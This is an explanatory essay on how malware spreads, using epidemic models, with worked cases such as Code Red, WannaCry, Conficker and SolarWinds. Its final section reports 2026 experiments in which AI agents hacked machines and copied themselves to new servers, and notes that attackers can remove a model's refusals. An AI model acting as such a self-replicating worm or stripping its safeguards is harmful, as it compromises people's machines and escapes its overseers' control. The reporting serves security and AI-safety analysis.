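Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that someone could build malware that evolves. Evolution requires replication, variation and differences in reproductive success. Malware already replicates, and antivirus programs remove some variants more often than others, so it lacks only variation in what it does. They suggest that malware could gain this variation by borrowing whole working functions from other software on the machine. A borrowed function is much less likely to harm the malware than a random change to a single byte, and might occasionally be useful to it.

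They answer the objection that evolution is slow by citing a long experiment on *E. coli*, in which one strain evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. They say computer viruses could go through that many generations within weeks.

But a fast worm runs out of new machines after few generations. In the simple equation for Code Red, every infected machine is equally likely to cause the next infection. If the worm starts on one machine and infects 359,000, the average infected machine is only about 12 infections from the first. To reach 31,500 generations in three weeks, each line of descent would need a new infection about once a minute, so owners would have to keep cleaning machines extremely quickly and leaving them open to reinfection. A virus that infects files could go through many generations on a single computer, but it would then adapt mainly to that computer's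 software.

The proposal also remains theoretical. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a few failed attempts, including a worm called Zellome, and say that self-evolving malware had yet to appear. *Taking the redpill* (2011) describes an experiment with evolving programs on ordinary PC processors, but the experiment involved almost no natural selection, so it doesn't show what would happen to malware under constant pressure from antivirus programs.

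### Who built the crossings

Several well-known pieces of malware have run on more than one kind of machine. In each case, people had built what made this possible, though not always the people who wrote the malware.

| Malware | Crossing | Who built it | What the machines shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | VAX and Sun computers | Robert Morris, who supplied a version for each | Closely related versions of Unix |
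| Concept | Windows PCs and Macintoshes | Microsoft, which made Word run the same macros on both | Word |
| Wazzu | Older versions of Word to Word 97 | Microsoft, whose converter translated the macros | Word documents |
| Mirai | Cameras, routers and recorders with different processors | Its authors, who compiled a version for each processor | Linux and factory passwords |
| Stuxnet | Windows PCs to industrial controllers | Its authors, who wrote separate code for the controllers | Siemens's programming software |

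Mirai, for example, could not adapt itself to new types of processor. Michael Bailey, who helped write the 2017 study of the botnet, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that each new type required human work, at the very least to recompile the program.

Concept didn't need a separate version for each kind of machine, because Word itself read the macros and carried out their commands. The virus could run wherever a compatible version of Word did, whatever the processor. *MS-Word Macro Viruses* calls it the first multi-platform virus and lists three families of Windows and the Macintosh among the systems it worked on. The Morris worm had run on two kinds of computer seven years earlier, but it was a worm rather than a virus.

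For a Word virus, a different human language could be more of an obstacle than a different processor. Word's commands had different names in different languages, so a virus that took over the English "FileSaveAs" command did not work in a German copy. The CAP virus worked in every language version, which Bontchev gives as one reason it spread around the world within weeks.

Microsoft created another crossing in 1997. Word 97 used a new macro language, so Microsoft included a converter that automatically translated the macros in old documents. In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev explains that the converter translated viruses too, so users could create a new virus just by opening an infected document. Microsoft had added a filter for some well-known viruses, but a widely distributed test version lacked it. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, somebody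 probably used that version to open a document with the Wazzu virus, and the translated virus spread around the world.

A macro virus converted to run in Word 97 still had to find hosts and pass between them, as a pathogen must in a new species. About a thousand macro viruses for older versions of Word existed when Word 97 came out. A year and a half later, Bontchev found only five converted ones on a standard list of viruses in circulation, though he gives the number as two elsewhere in his paper. He suggests that companies were slow to upgrade and that the filter stopped many of the most common viruses. Viruses with encrypted macros also could not copy themselves after conversion, and a later update to Word 97 stopped the converted viruses from spreading.

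Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, looks most like a jump between distant species. It spread among Windows PCs, partly on USB drives, and changed the programs in Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Engineers program these controllers with Siemens software on Windows PCs, and Stuxnet used the same software to install its own code. Its developers, who most analysts believe worked for the US and Israeli governments, had to know both systems in detail. The controllers did not pass Stuxnet on to other controllers, so they were dead-end hosts, like people who catch rabies from dogs.

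The boundaries between kinds of machine therefore depend more on software than on hardware. Most worms cannot spread between two identical PCs if one runs Windows and the other Linux, but the Concept virus could spread between a PC and a Macintosh if both had Word.

### The argument about monoculture

If malware rarely crosses between kinds of software, it should spread less when people use many different kinds. A monoculture is a population of machines that run the same software and so share the same flaws. Geer thinks, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997.

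The best-known case against monoculture is *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003). They cite figures that put Windows at 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the US in 2002. They were most concerned about what they called cascade failure, in which each infected machine attacks others. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because the spares have the same flaws. They concluded that governments should help break the monoculture.

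The publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report appeared.

Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common software suffers more from malware. Attackers prefer it because it offers more victims, and their worms succeed more often because more of the machines they try are vulnerable. To estimate the second effect with the SIR model, suppose a worm has an R0 of 4 when every machine runs the same software. If owners divide equally among several incompatible systems and the worm can infect only one of them, R0 falls to 4 divided by the number of systems.

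| Number of systems | R0 | Share of all machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.8 | Almost none |

With five systems, even machines with the flaw are fairly safe, because the worm rarely finds another vulnerable machine. But this protection depends on a low R0. At Code Red's early rate, a server that stayed infected for a day would have infected about 43 others. Variety alone would have stopped it only if servers had been divided among more than 43 equally common systems.

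Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later criticised its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. He says the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the monoculture argument, because Storm spread mainly through e-mails that people had to open, so its reach also depended on how careful they were. Schneier adds that a second operating system provides little variety compared with the genetic variety of living things. A company that uses two must also employ people who can secure both, and an attacker may need to break into only one of them.

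Cost was also the main objection in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed debate between Geer and Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft. Geer called diversity of platforms "the only answer". Aucsmith replied that companies standardise their computers as airlines standardise their aircraft, to save money on purchasing and maintenance, despite the risk of a design defect in one type. But a defective aircraft doesn't cause defects in the aircraft next to it, which weakens his comparison.

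Outbreaks provide some evidence that using different software helps protect against malware. For example, federal agencies without Outlook escaped the worst of ILOVEYOU. But no one had assigned mail programs at random, so these agencies may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

The share of computers that run Windows is also a poor measure of how many machines a worm can infect. Geer and colleagues write that Nimda and Slammer attacked millions of Windows computers, but Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, because it needed Microsoft's database software as well as Windows.

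### Witty, a worm for one company's products

Witty attacked an even smaller population. It spread through a flaw in firewall and security programs from Internet Security Systems. These were Windows products, according to a news report from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and a Windows PC without them was not susceptible. The worm appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004, California time, one day after the flaw became public. It also repeatedly overwrote random parts of the infected computer's disk.

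Colleen Shannon and David Moore of CAIDA, a research group that measures Internet traffic, observed the Witty worm by monitoring a block of unused addresses that covered 1/256 of the Internet. They estimated that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable and that Witty had infected most of them after about 45 minutes. It could spread this fast through so few machines because it sent packets rapidly and started on more than 100 machines at once.

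The equation for random probing, *K* = *sN*/2^32, fits these figures well. At the peak of the spread, the average infected machine sent 970 packets per second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, *K* is 9.8 per hour, more than five times Code Red's value, even though Code Red had 30 times as many targets. CAIDA counted 160 infected machines after 30 seconds. Starting from that count, the equation gives about 40 minutes for Witty to infect 90% of its targets, compared with about 70 minutes if it had started on one machine.

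The true number of infections may have been higher. Mikko, a researcher at F-Secure, argued in *Witty once more* (2004) that many machines damaged themselves before anyone could observe them and that others were behind additional firewalls. The worm also generated random addresses incorrectly. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, calculated that this kept it from ever contacting about 10% of all Internet addresses. A vulnerable machine at one of those addresses was safe from direct attack over the Internet simply because of its address.

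The Witty worm offers evidence for both sides of the monoculture debate. Using a small company's software did not protect its customers, many of whom had installed it specifically to be safer. But Witty could not spread from ISS products to the hundreds of millions of other Windows computers, so it infected only a tiny fraction of the machines it contacted. Weaver told eWeek that it could have spread as fast as Slammer if it had attacked a more common product.

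### Making identical software different

Companies can also get some diversity without buying different software. Each copy of a program can do the same things but arrange its parts differently in memory, so an exploit that works on one machine fails on the next. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity of this kind is a sensible defence. In 2006, Microsoft announced such a feature for Windows Vista, which gave Geer a sense of "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

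Suppose a program has 256 possible arrangements and an exploit works on only one. If Code Red had faced this defence, and each failed attempt had left the server running in a new arrangement, its *K* would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.007 per hour. The number of infected servers would have taken about four days to double, instead of 23 minutes. Owners would have had much more time to install the patch, without needing more than one operating system.

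Rearranging memory does not protect against an exploit that does not depend on the arrangement or can discover it. Most of WannaCry's victims in 2017 ran Windows 7, which rearranges its memory in this way, but the worm's exploit still worked on them. Rearranging memory also does not stop malware from using stolen passwords, as NotPetya could on any Windows machine that accepted them.

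## What do epidemic models miss when people steer the attack and the defence?

In the SIR model, the infection rate β and the removal rate γ are constants, but in a malware outbreak people partly control both. A worm's author can decide how fast it spreads, where it starts and when it stops, and defenders can sometimes change the rates for the whole Internet in an afternoon. A model fitted to the first day of an outbreak can't predict the decisions people make on the second day.

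### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

On 12 May 2017, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw reports that malware was hitting hospitals all over the UK. He tells the story in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), written under his pen name, MalwareTech. He ran a copy of the malware, WannaCry, on a test machine, saw it contact an unregistered web domain, and registered the domain. His job was to track botnets, and he had registered several thousand such domains in the past year. He expected this one to show him how many machines were infected.

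Registering the domain stopped the worm. Each time WannaCry started on a machine, it first tried to connect to this domain. It quit if the connection succeeded; otherwise, it encrypted the machine's files and attacked other machines. Hutchins learned this only in the evening. An employee who checked the code told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption, while a researcher at another company had just posted the opposite. To find out who was right, Hutchins ran the worm again. It did nothing while the domain was reachable, but encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

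Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to hinder analysts. Analysts often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist. An answer from an unregistered domain would suggest that the malware was in a sandbox. Once Hutchins owned the domain, every copy that could reach it got an answer.

Halstead and Righetti write that the switch halted the attack after seven hours. In the equations, β dropped to nearly zero at a time no one could have predicted from the growth curve. A company that blocked the domain because it looked suspicious would have lost this protection, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017), dated 15 May, reports a new version with a different domain, which Check Point had just registered.

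Records from the National Health Service (NHS) show how such a switch can distort the data. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and related services, and locked them out of devices. Of these, 29 were in two regions. NHS England believes the worm reached those regions early in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain. An analyst who estimated a separate β for each region might have concluded that these two had unusually vulnerable networks.

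Another 46 trusts reported disruption, although NHS England did not class them as infected. Some had shut down their e-mail and other systems as a precaution. A model that counts only infected machines misses this disruption, which came from the defenders' decisions.

### Limits that attackers choose

CAIDA found that most machines infected with Code Red stopped probing in the hour before midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to switch from infecting machines to attacking a website. To explain this drop by removal alone, a model would need an enormous γ for that hour, although the machines had not been cleaned. Staniford and colleagues write that infected machines with inaccurate clocks kept the worm going, which allowed it to spread again on 1 August. Code Red II had a more final limit and died by design on 1 October 2001.

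Stuxnet's developers had a reason to limit its spread, because every extra infection made discovery more likely. They limited each infected USB drive to infecting three computers and set the worm to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. But the USB limit did not guarantee that the outbreak would die out, because each drive could still infect more than one computer. Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where that limit did not apply. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most in Iran but many in other countries.

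NotPetya also spread beyond its intended area, and did more damage. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to Russia and write that its developers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. They put Ukraine's share of infections at 75%, citing a report that the antivirus company ESET published on the day of the outbreak. That count is early and includes only the infected machines ESET could see.

The attackers could choose NotPetya's first victims by starting from Ukrainian accounting software, but they had much less control over where it went next. If a multinational company had connected the computers in its Kyiv office to its headquarters, the worm could spread from one to the other. In a model with two groups of machines, one in Ukraine and one elsewhere, the attackers choose which group is infected first, but the rate of infection between the groups depends on how companies have arranged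 their networks.

### A worm with remote updates

Conficker's authors could change their worm after releasing it. Infected machines accepted only updates with the authors' digital signature, so defenders could not send a fake update that removed the worm. At first, the machines looked for updates on a daily list of 250 domains. In February 2009, Microsoft and the organisations that manage domain names began blocking the listed domains before the authors could register them. A version that appeared on 4 March expanded the daily list to 50,000 domains, and each infected machine tried 500 of them a day.

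This version could not infect new machines, so a computer that received it stayed infected but its β fell to zero. Another version, on 7 April, restored the attack on the Windows network flaw. It deleted itself on 3 May, leaving the March version behind. For computers that received both updates, the infection rate therefore rose again in April and returned to zero in May. All three changes were unrelated to how many susceptible machines were left.

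The defenders regarded keeping the malware's authors from taking control of the botnet as their biggest achievement, and failing to clean the infected machines as their biggest failure. An epidemic curve would show only the failure, because a machine still counts as infected even if nobody can command it.

### How many machines need the patch?

Defenders can change the course of an outbreak before it begins, by patching. Suppose owners have patched a share *p* of the machines that would otherwise be vulnerable. An infected machine makes as many attempts as before, but only a share 1 − *p* of those that would have worked now succeed. Each infected machine therefore infects R0(1 − *p*) others at the start. The outbreak cannot grow if this number is below 1:

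R0(1 − p) < 1

p > 1 − 1/R0

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people need a vaccine. For measles with an R0 of 15, it gives 93%.

For a worm that probes at random, R0 is the early hourly infection rate *K* multiplied by the average number of hours a machine stays infected. For Code Red, *K* was 1.8. If owners cleaned or disconnected each infected server after an hour on average, R0 would be 1.8 and they would have to patch 44% of servers in advance. If they took a day, R0 would be 43.2 and they would have to patch 98%. The table shows the same calculation for two faster worms, using their early growth rates.

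| Worm | *K* per hour | Infected for 10 minutes | Infected for 1 hour | Infected for 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.8 | None | 44% | 98% |
| Witty | 9.8 | 39% | 90% | 99.6% |
| Slammer | 295 | 98% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Code Red's return on 1 August 2001 provides a rough test. Patching had reduced *K* to 0.7, so the worm could grow only if servers stayed infected for more than about an hour and a half. Most owners took much longer than that to clean their servers, and the worm spread again.

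Patching fewer machines than the threshold requires still slows the spread. If owners had patched 80% of the servers before July, the number of Code Red infections would at first have taken nearly two hours to double, instead of 23 minutes. But the formula assumes that the unpatched machines are scattered evenly. If a company has patched 98% of its computers but none in one office, malware could still spread through that office.

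### Where the comparison with vaccination breaks down

A software company can send a finished patch to every customer at once, whereas each dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and then given to a person. Defenders could therefore in principle go from no protection to nearly full protection in a day, which no vaccination campaign can do.

In practice, many machines remain unpatched for months. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) noted that it took 16 days for most servers to eliminate the flaw that Code Red used, and that thousands still had it after six weeks. WannaCry is a clearer case because the warnings were specific. The National Audit Office reports that NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to patch. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had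 inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none passed, but it could not order them to fix the problems.

Unsupported software was only a small part of the problem. Most of the infected NHS devices that NHS Digital identified ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available. Trusts could also have protected unpatched machines by managing their Internet firewalls properly. The local staff who ran the machines had not taken these steps.

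The other difference is speed. Moore and colleagues point out that worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than the older viruses that people carried on disks, while owners still clean machines at roughly the same pace. A threshold that looked achievable for a disk virus can therefore be out of reach for a worm. Slammer, for example, infected most of its targets within ten minutes, less time than many companies would need to organise a response.

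### How fast must a quarantine be?

Since patches arrive too late for a fast worm, Moore and colleagues asked whether the network could contain it. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending 10 probes per second. They assumed that every machine on the Internet took part in the defence and received each warning at the same moment. They ran at least 100 simulated outbreaks and called a defence completely effective if, in at least 95% of them, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. They chose this threshold so that the defence would still work if the worm happened to find a few vulnerable machines early.

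One defence was address blacklisting, in which machines refuse all traffic from addresses known to be infected. It worked only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, because a longer delay lets R0 rise above 1. The simulated worm's *K* is 10 × 360,000/2^32 per second, or about 3 per hour, so an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to infect another. If everyone blocks it at that point, it has infected one other machine on average, and R0 is 1. The same calculation gives 33 minutes for Code Red, with a *K* of 1.8 per hour, and 12 seconds for Slammer.

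The other defence, content filtering, recognises the worm's data and blocks it whatever address it comes from. It allowed a reaction time of up to two hours, because a single filter stops every copy, whereas blacklisting needs a new warning for each infected machine. Filtering still works if the worm spreads freely at first, as long as few machines are infected when the filter becomes active. In two hours, an average outbreak that starts on one machine grows to about 420 machines out of 360,000.

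Faster worms leave defenders much less time. For a worm that sends 100 probes per second, Moore and colleagues found that blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

An attacker can also skip the slow early phase. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that starts with a list of 10,000 to 50,000 probably vulnerable machines and infects the ones that are vulnerable within seconds. A simulated Code Red that starts with 1,000 infected machines reaches 1% of its targets after 25 minutes on average, so a filter that needs two hours would be far too late.

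All these times are based on everyone taking part. Moore and colleagues then used a map of the Internet from July 2001 to test content filtering with partial coverage and a two-hour reaction time. When customers in 75% of the Internet's component networks filtered their own connections, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks, mostly large Internet providers, kept infections below 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through them.

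In the simulations, even filters at the top 100 networks could not keep a worm that sent 100 probes per second from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted. They covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread along the rest. The simulations also assumed that defenders never mistake normal traffic for a worm. A system that blocks traffic across the Internet within two minutes leaves no time for a person to check for such a mistake.

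### Mass failure without contagion

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software. Windows machines that received it crashed, and many could not start again until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. No attacker was involved, and no crashed machine passed the fault to another.

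An SIR model would predict the wrong curve for this event. Suppose that every 15 minutes, half of the machines still without an update download it. The table compares this with a contagion that starts with 0.1% of machines infected and, after an hour, has reached the same share of machines as the update.

| Minutes | One source | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 75% | 11% |
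| 45 | 88% | 58% |
| 60 | 94% | 94% |

If defenders stop the event after 15 minutes, they save nearly every machine from the contagion but only half from the faulty update.

The remedies differ too. Isolating a crashed machine protects nobody else, and there is no threshold of protected machines above which the rest are safe. Sending the update to a small group first would help much more. If CrowdStrike had tried it on 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a slower release also leaves machines exposed to new attacks for longer, which is why security companies send updates to everyone quickly.

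The SolarWinds compromise also came from one source, but an attacker was behind it. Spies whom the US government later identified as Russian broke into SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, and hid a back door in its updates. SolarWinds distributed these updates from March 2020 and said up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The attackers then chose a much smaller number to spy on, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

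In an epidemic model, a software update moves machines from susceptible to removed, but the SolarWinds update moved them to infected, so customers who updated promptly were exposed to an attack they would have avoided by waiting. The number of infected customers is also a poor measure of the harm, because the attackers ignored most of them. Cleaning up one customer's machines did not protect the others while SolarWinds was still distributing the back door, so the most useful defences were better protection for the system that produced the updates and checks on the updates themselves.

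Some events need a model that covers both infection from a single source and spread between machines. NotPetya, for example, reached its first victims through a software update and then spread from machine to machine. A modeller can represent this with one term for infections from the update and another for infections from other machines, but must recognise that both are happening, because a total count of infected machines does not separate them.

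### Can models include decisions?

Modellers have replies to much of this. One is to let the rates vary over time. Zou and colleagues let the infection rate, β, fall as Code Red congested the network, and Märtens and colleagues let the cure rate change over six years of Conficker. A modeller could describe WannaCry by setting β to zero after seven hours. A second approach, optimal control, treats the defenders' actions as variables and searches for the values that give the lowest total cost.

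Ghosh and Kumar do this in their 2026 model of malware on Internet-connected devices. It is called SEIRV, for susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered and vaccinated. Defenders choose *c*₁, the rate at which they protect susceptible devices, and *c*₂, the rate at which they clean infected ones. The cost to minimise is:

J = m₀ × (average share infected) + k₁c₁ + k₂c₂

Here *m*₀ is the cost of infection, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the costs of protecting and cleaning. Earlier studies mostly used a method that improves an initial guess step by step, but it can get stuck at a solution that beats its close neighbours without being the best overall. Ghosh and Kumar add random jumps, some of them to worse solutions, so that the search can escape. From several starting points, their search reached the same answer, which was to protect 1% of susceptible devices and clean 8% of infected ones per day.

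The paper concludes that about 89% of the control effort should go to cleaning. In its simulations, which started with about a billion devices, cleaning 10% of infected devices a day reduced peak infections from 800 million to on the order of 100,000. Protecting 10% of susceptible devices a day left the peak in the hundreds of millions or not far below. Doing both kept it under 150 devices.

But this preference for cleaning depends heavily on the assumption that owners sometimes reset healthy devices on their own initiative but never infected ones. Without treatment, an infected device stays infected until its owner discards it, after 2,500 days on average. Restarting a device removed Mirai, so for malware like that the model would overstate how much organised cleaning adds. The costs are also hypothetical, as Ghosh and Kumar say. They set *m*₀ to 1, *k*₁ to 0.2 and *k*₂ to 0.3, reasoning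 that infection costs the most and protection the least, and different values could change the answer.

Ghosh and Kumar also fitted the model to records of Windows malware, using a β that rises and then falls, and estimated the effect of acting late. The number of infections prevented fell roughly exponentially with the delay. This supports early action, but the records didn't include what defenders had done. Ghosh and Kumar assumed that the changing β had absorbed the average effect of those measures. Their estimate therefore adds a new intervention to a curve that already includes the effects of older ones, and it can't separate the two.

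Optimal control also assumes that the attacker doesn't respond to the defence, whereas Conficker's developers did. Game theory lets both sides choose, each taking the other's options into account. Suppose an attacker can release either a fast worm or a slow one that hides in normal traffic, and a company can afford either automatic filters or careful inspection of its machines. The numbers are invented and give the share of machines infected.

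| | Filters | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Fast worm | 5% | 80% |
| Slow worm | 60% | 10% |

If the attacker knows that the company always uses filters, they can choose the slow worm and infect 60%. If the company instead chooses at random, with a 56% chance of filters, either worm infects 38% on average. Under an optimal-control model built for a fast worm, the best defence would have been filters every time.

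However, the calculation requires knowing every number in that table in advance, as well as the attacker's goal. It assumes that the attacker wants to infect as many machines as possible, which Stuxnet's creators did not. The most important parameter in the WannaCry outbreak was the time at which β fell to zero, and nobody chose that time as part of a strategy. The attackers probably included the kill switch to avoid analysis, and Hutchins activated it while trying to count infections. A modeller can add the switch to the equations now, but on the morning of 12 May nobody could have predicted when it would be activated.

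## Can malware that runs an AI model adapt to machines it was not written for?

Malware that runs an AI model can adapt to unfamiliar machines to some extent. In 2026, researchers tested worms that use an AI model to work out how to attack each machine. One broke into both Linux and Windows machines without a fixed exploit. In a separate test, a small model set up the software it needed on eight kinds of hardware. But the researchers had planted weaknesses in the targets or left them open. These worms also needed far more memory, data transfer and time than a worm like Slammer.

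An AI worm uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own, including computer code. When an ordinary worm's exploit almost fits a machine, the attack fails and the worm can't improve it. When an AI worm's attack fails, the model can use the error message to write a different one. The worm can therefore change without the copying errors that let a pathogen adapt to a new species.

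### Breaking into unfamiliar systems

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released such a worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines representing a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices (everyday devices with a network connection, such as cameras). The machines ran several versions of Linux and three of Windows Server. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness. Some were known software flaws, including the one WannaCry had exploited, and others were mistakes such as default passwords and badly written web pages. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without helping the worm.

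The worm used an open-weight model from 2025. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numbers that determine its output, and run it on their own hardware. This one fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. (A GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once, which language models require.)

A small model soon loses track of a long attack, so the researchers put it inside a harness, ordinary software that feeds it information and carries out its choices. At each step, the harness makes separate calls to the model to propose a plan, check the plan against earlier failures, pick an action, record what the worm has found, and assess whether it is making progress. Once the worm has administrator rights on a machine, it copies the harness there and starts it.

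In an average run on a network of 33 machines, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). Press reports of a 75% success rate probably come from the paper's statement that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

The worm's success rates were similar against known software flaws (52%) and mistakes in how a machine was set up (55%). This is good evidence of adaptation, because a mistake in one company's web page has no published exploit. The worm had more trouble on Windows, where getting from an ordinary account to administrator rights was one of its weaker skills. This was partly because most advice on managing Windows is written for people using windows and menus, while the worm could only type commands.

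Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts on them. It relied on public documents about the flaws, which the harness could look up, rather than discovering them itself. For two of the three, a single document with exploit instructions was enough. Even so, a worm that can use a flaw days after its publication leaves owners much less time to install a patch than the roughly two months WannaCry's victims had.

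People still did a lot of the adapting. Guan and colleagues gave the harness tools that hide the differences between operating systems, and a library of advice on attack techniques. They also wrote one set of tools for installing the worm on all 33 machines, because the model kept making errors when it tried to do this by itself. With those tools, the model started a copy of the worm on 88% of the machines it had broken into.

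The network was also much easier to infect than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software. Having only vulnerable machines helps an AI worm more than a scanning worm. Slammer wasted one 404-byte packet on an address with no vulnerable machine, but this worm needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target. If only one machine in ten had a weakness it could use, it would spend most of its computing time on machines it could not infect.

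### What a second try is worth

A single attempt to break in succeeded only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a misplaced quotation mark. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from another infected machine. If every attempt had a 44% chance whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in three tries would be:

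1 − (1 − 0.44)³ = 0.82

The worm actually gained control of 70% of the machines in a week and copied itself to 62%. One possible explanation is that some machines were much harder to compromise than others. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half of the machines and 8% of the time on the other half. The first try still succeeds 44% of the time on average, but later tries succeed less often because most of the remaining machines are hard to compromise.

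| Tries per machine | All machines alike | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 82% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 78% |

The same thing happens in ordinary malware outbreaks that infect the most susceptible computers first and then slow down.

However, the totals alone do not prove that some machines were harder to break into than others. If the worm broke into each machine at most once per run, 23.1 successes at a 44% success rate imply about 52 attempts, or 1.6 per machine. Trying each of 33 identical machines up to twice, stopping after a success, would give almost the same result: 69% of machines broken into, with an average of 1.56 attempts per machine.

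The results for individual machines are better evidence. On one of the three machines with recent flaws, 15 of 17 attempts succeeded, but on another only 13 of 27 did. Guan and colleagues also note that easy machines are compromised after a few attempts, while hard ones accumulate many failures. They got the 52% and 55% success rates given above by counting each machine equally. Both are higher than the 44% for all attempts together, as we would expect if the hard machines took up a large share of the attempts.

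Retries were not independent either. The worm could enter some machines only with a password it had to find on another machine, so repeated attempts before it found the password did not improve its chances. A failed attempt could also leave the target's software unresponsive and make the next attempt fail. An epidemic model with a single fixed probability of infection per contact leaves out both effects.

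### Taking the model along

An AI worm has to run its model on machines it has infected if it is to keep spreading without its author's computers. Early tests of this ability examined the steps separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining computing resources, extracting a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. They found that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

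UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran the project, cautions that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still fail to put them together. If a process has five steps and each works 60% of the time, all five work only 8% of the time. The same caveat applies to a later result. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025, the institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

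In May, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told a model to break into a server through a flaw in its website, find login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Many models refused to take part in some runs, and the researchers left these runs out of their success rates. The last column of the table includes them.

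| Model | Successes | Share without refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for judging what a worm could do, because attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machine can remove or get around its refusals. But the highest score was not for self-replication, because the agents had no access to the weights of Claude and GPT, which run only on their developers' servers. These models installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The best result for a model that copied itself was 33%.

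In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. Each server had a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each.

This shows that a copy can continue the attack, but it barely tests whether a copy can cross between kinds of machine. All four servers ran Ubuntu Linux and had GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Each copy also found the next target under the same prearranged name, so it did not have to search. A chain of three successes is weak evidence about the reproduction number. If a copy succeeds on one target in three, it needs more than three suitable targets to produce more than one successor on average.

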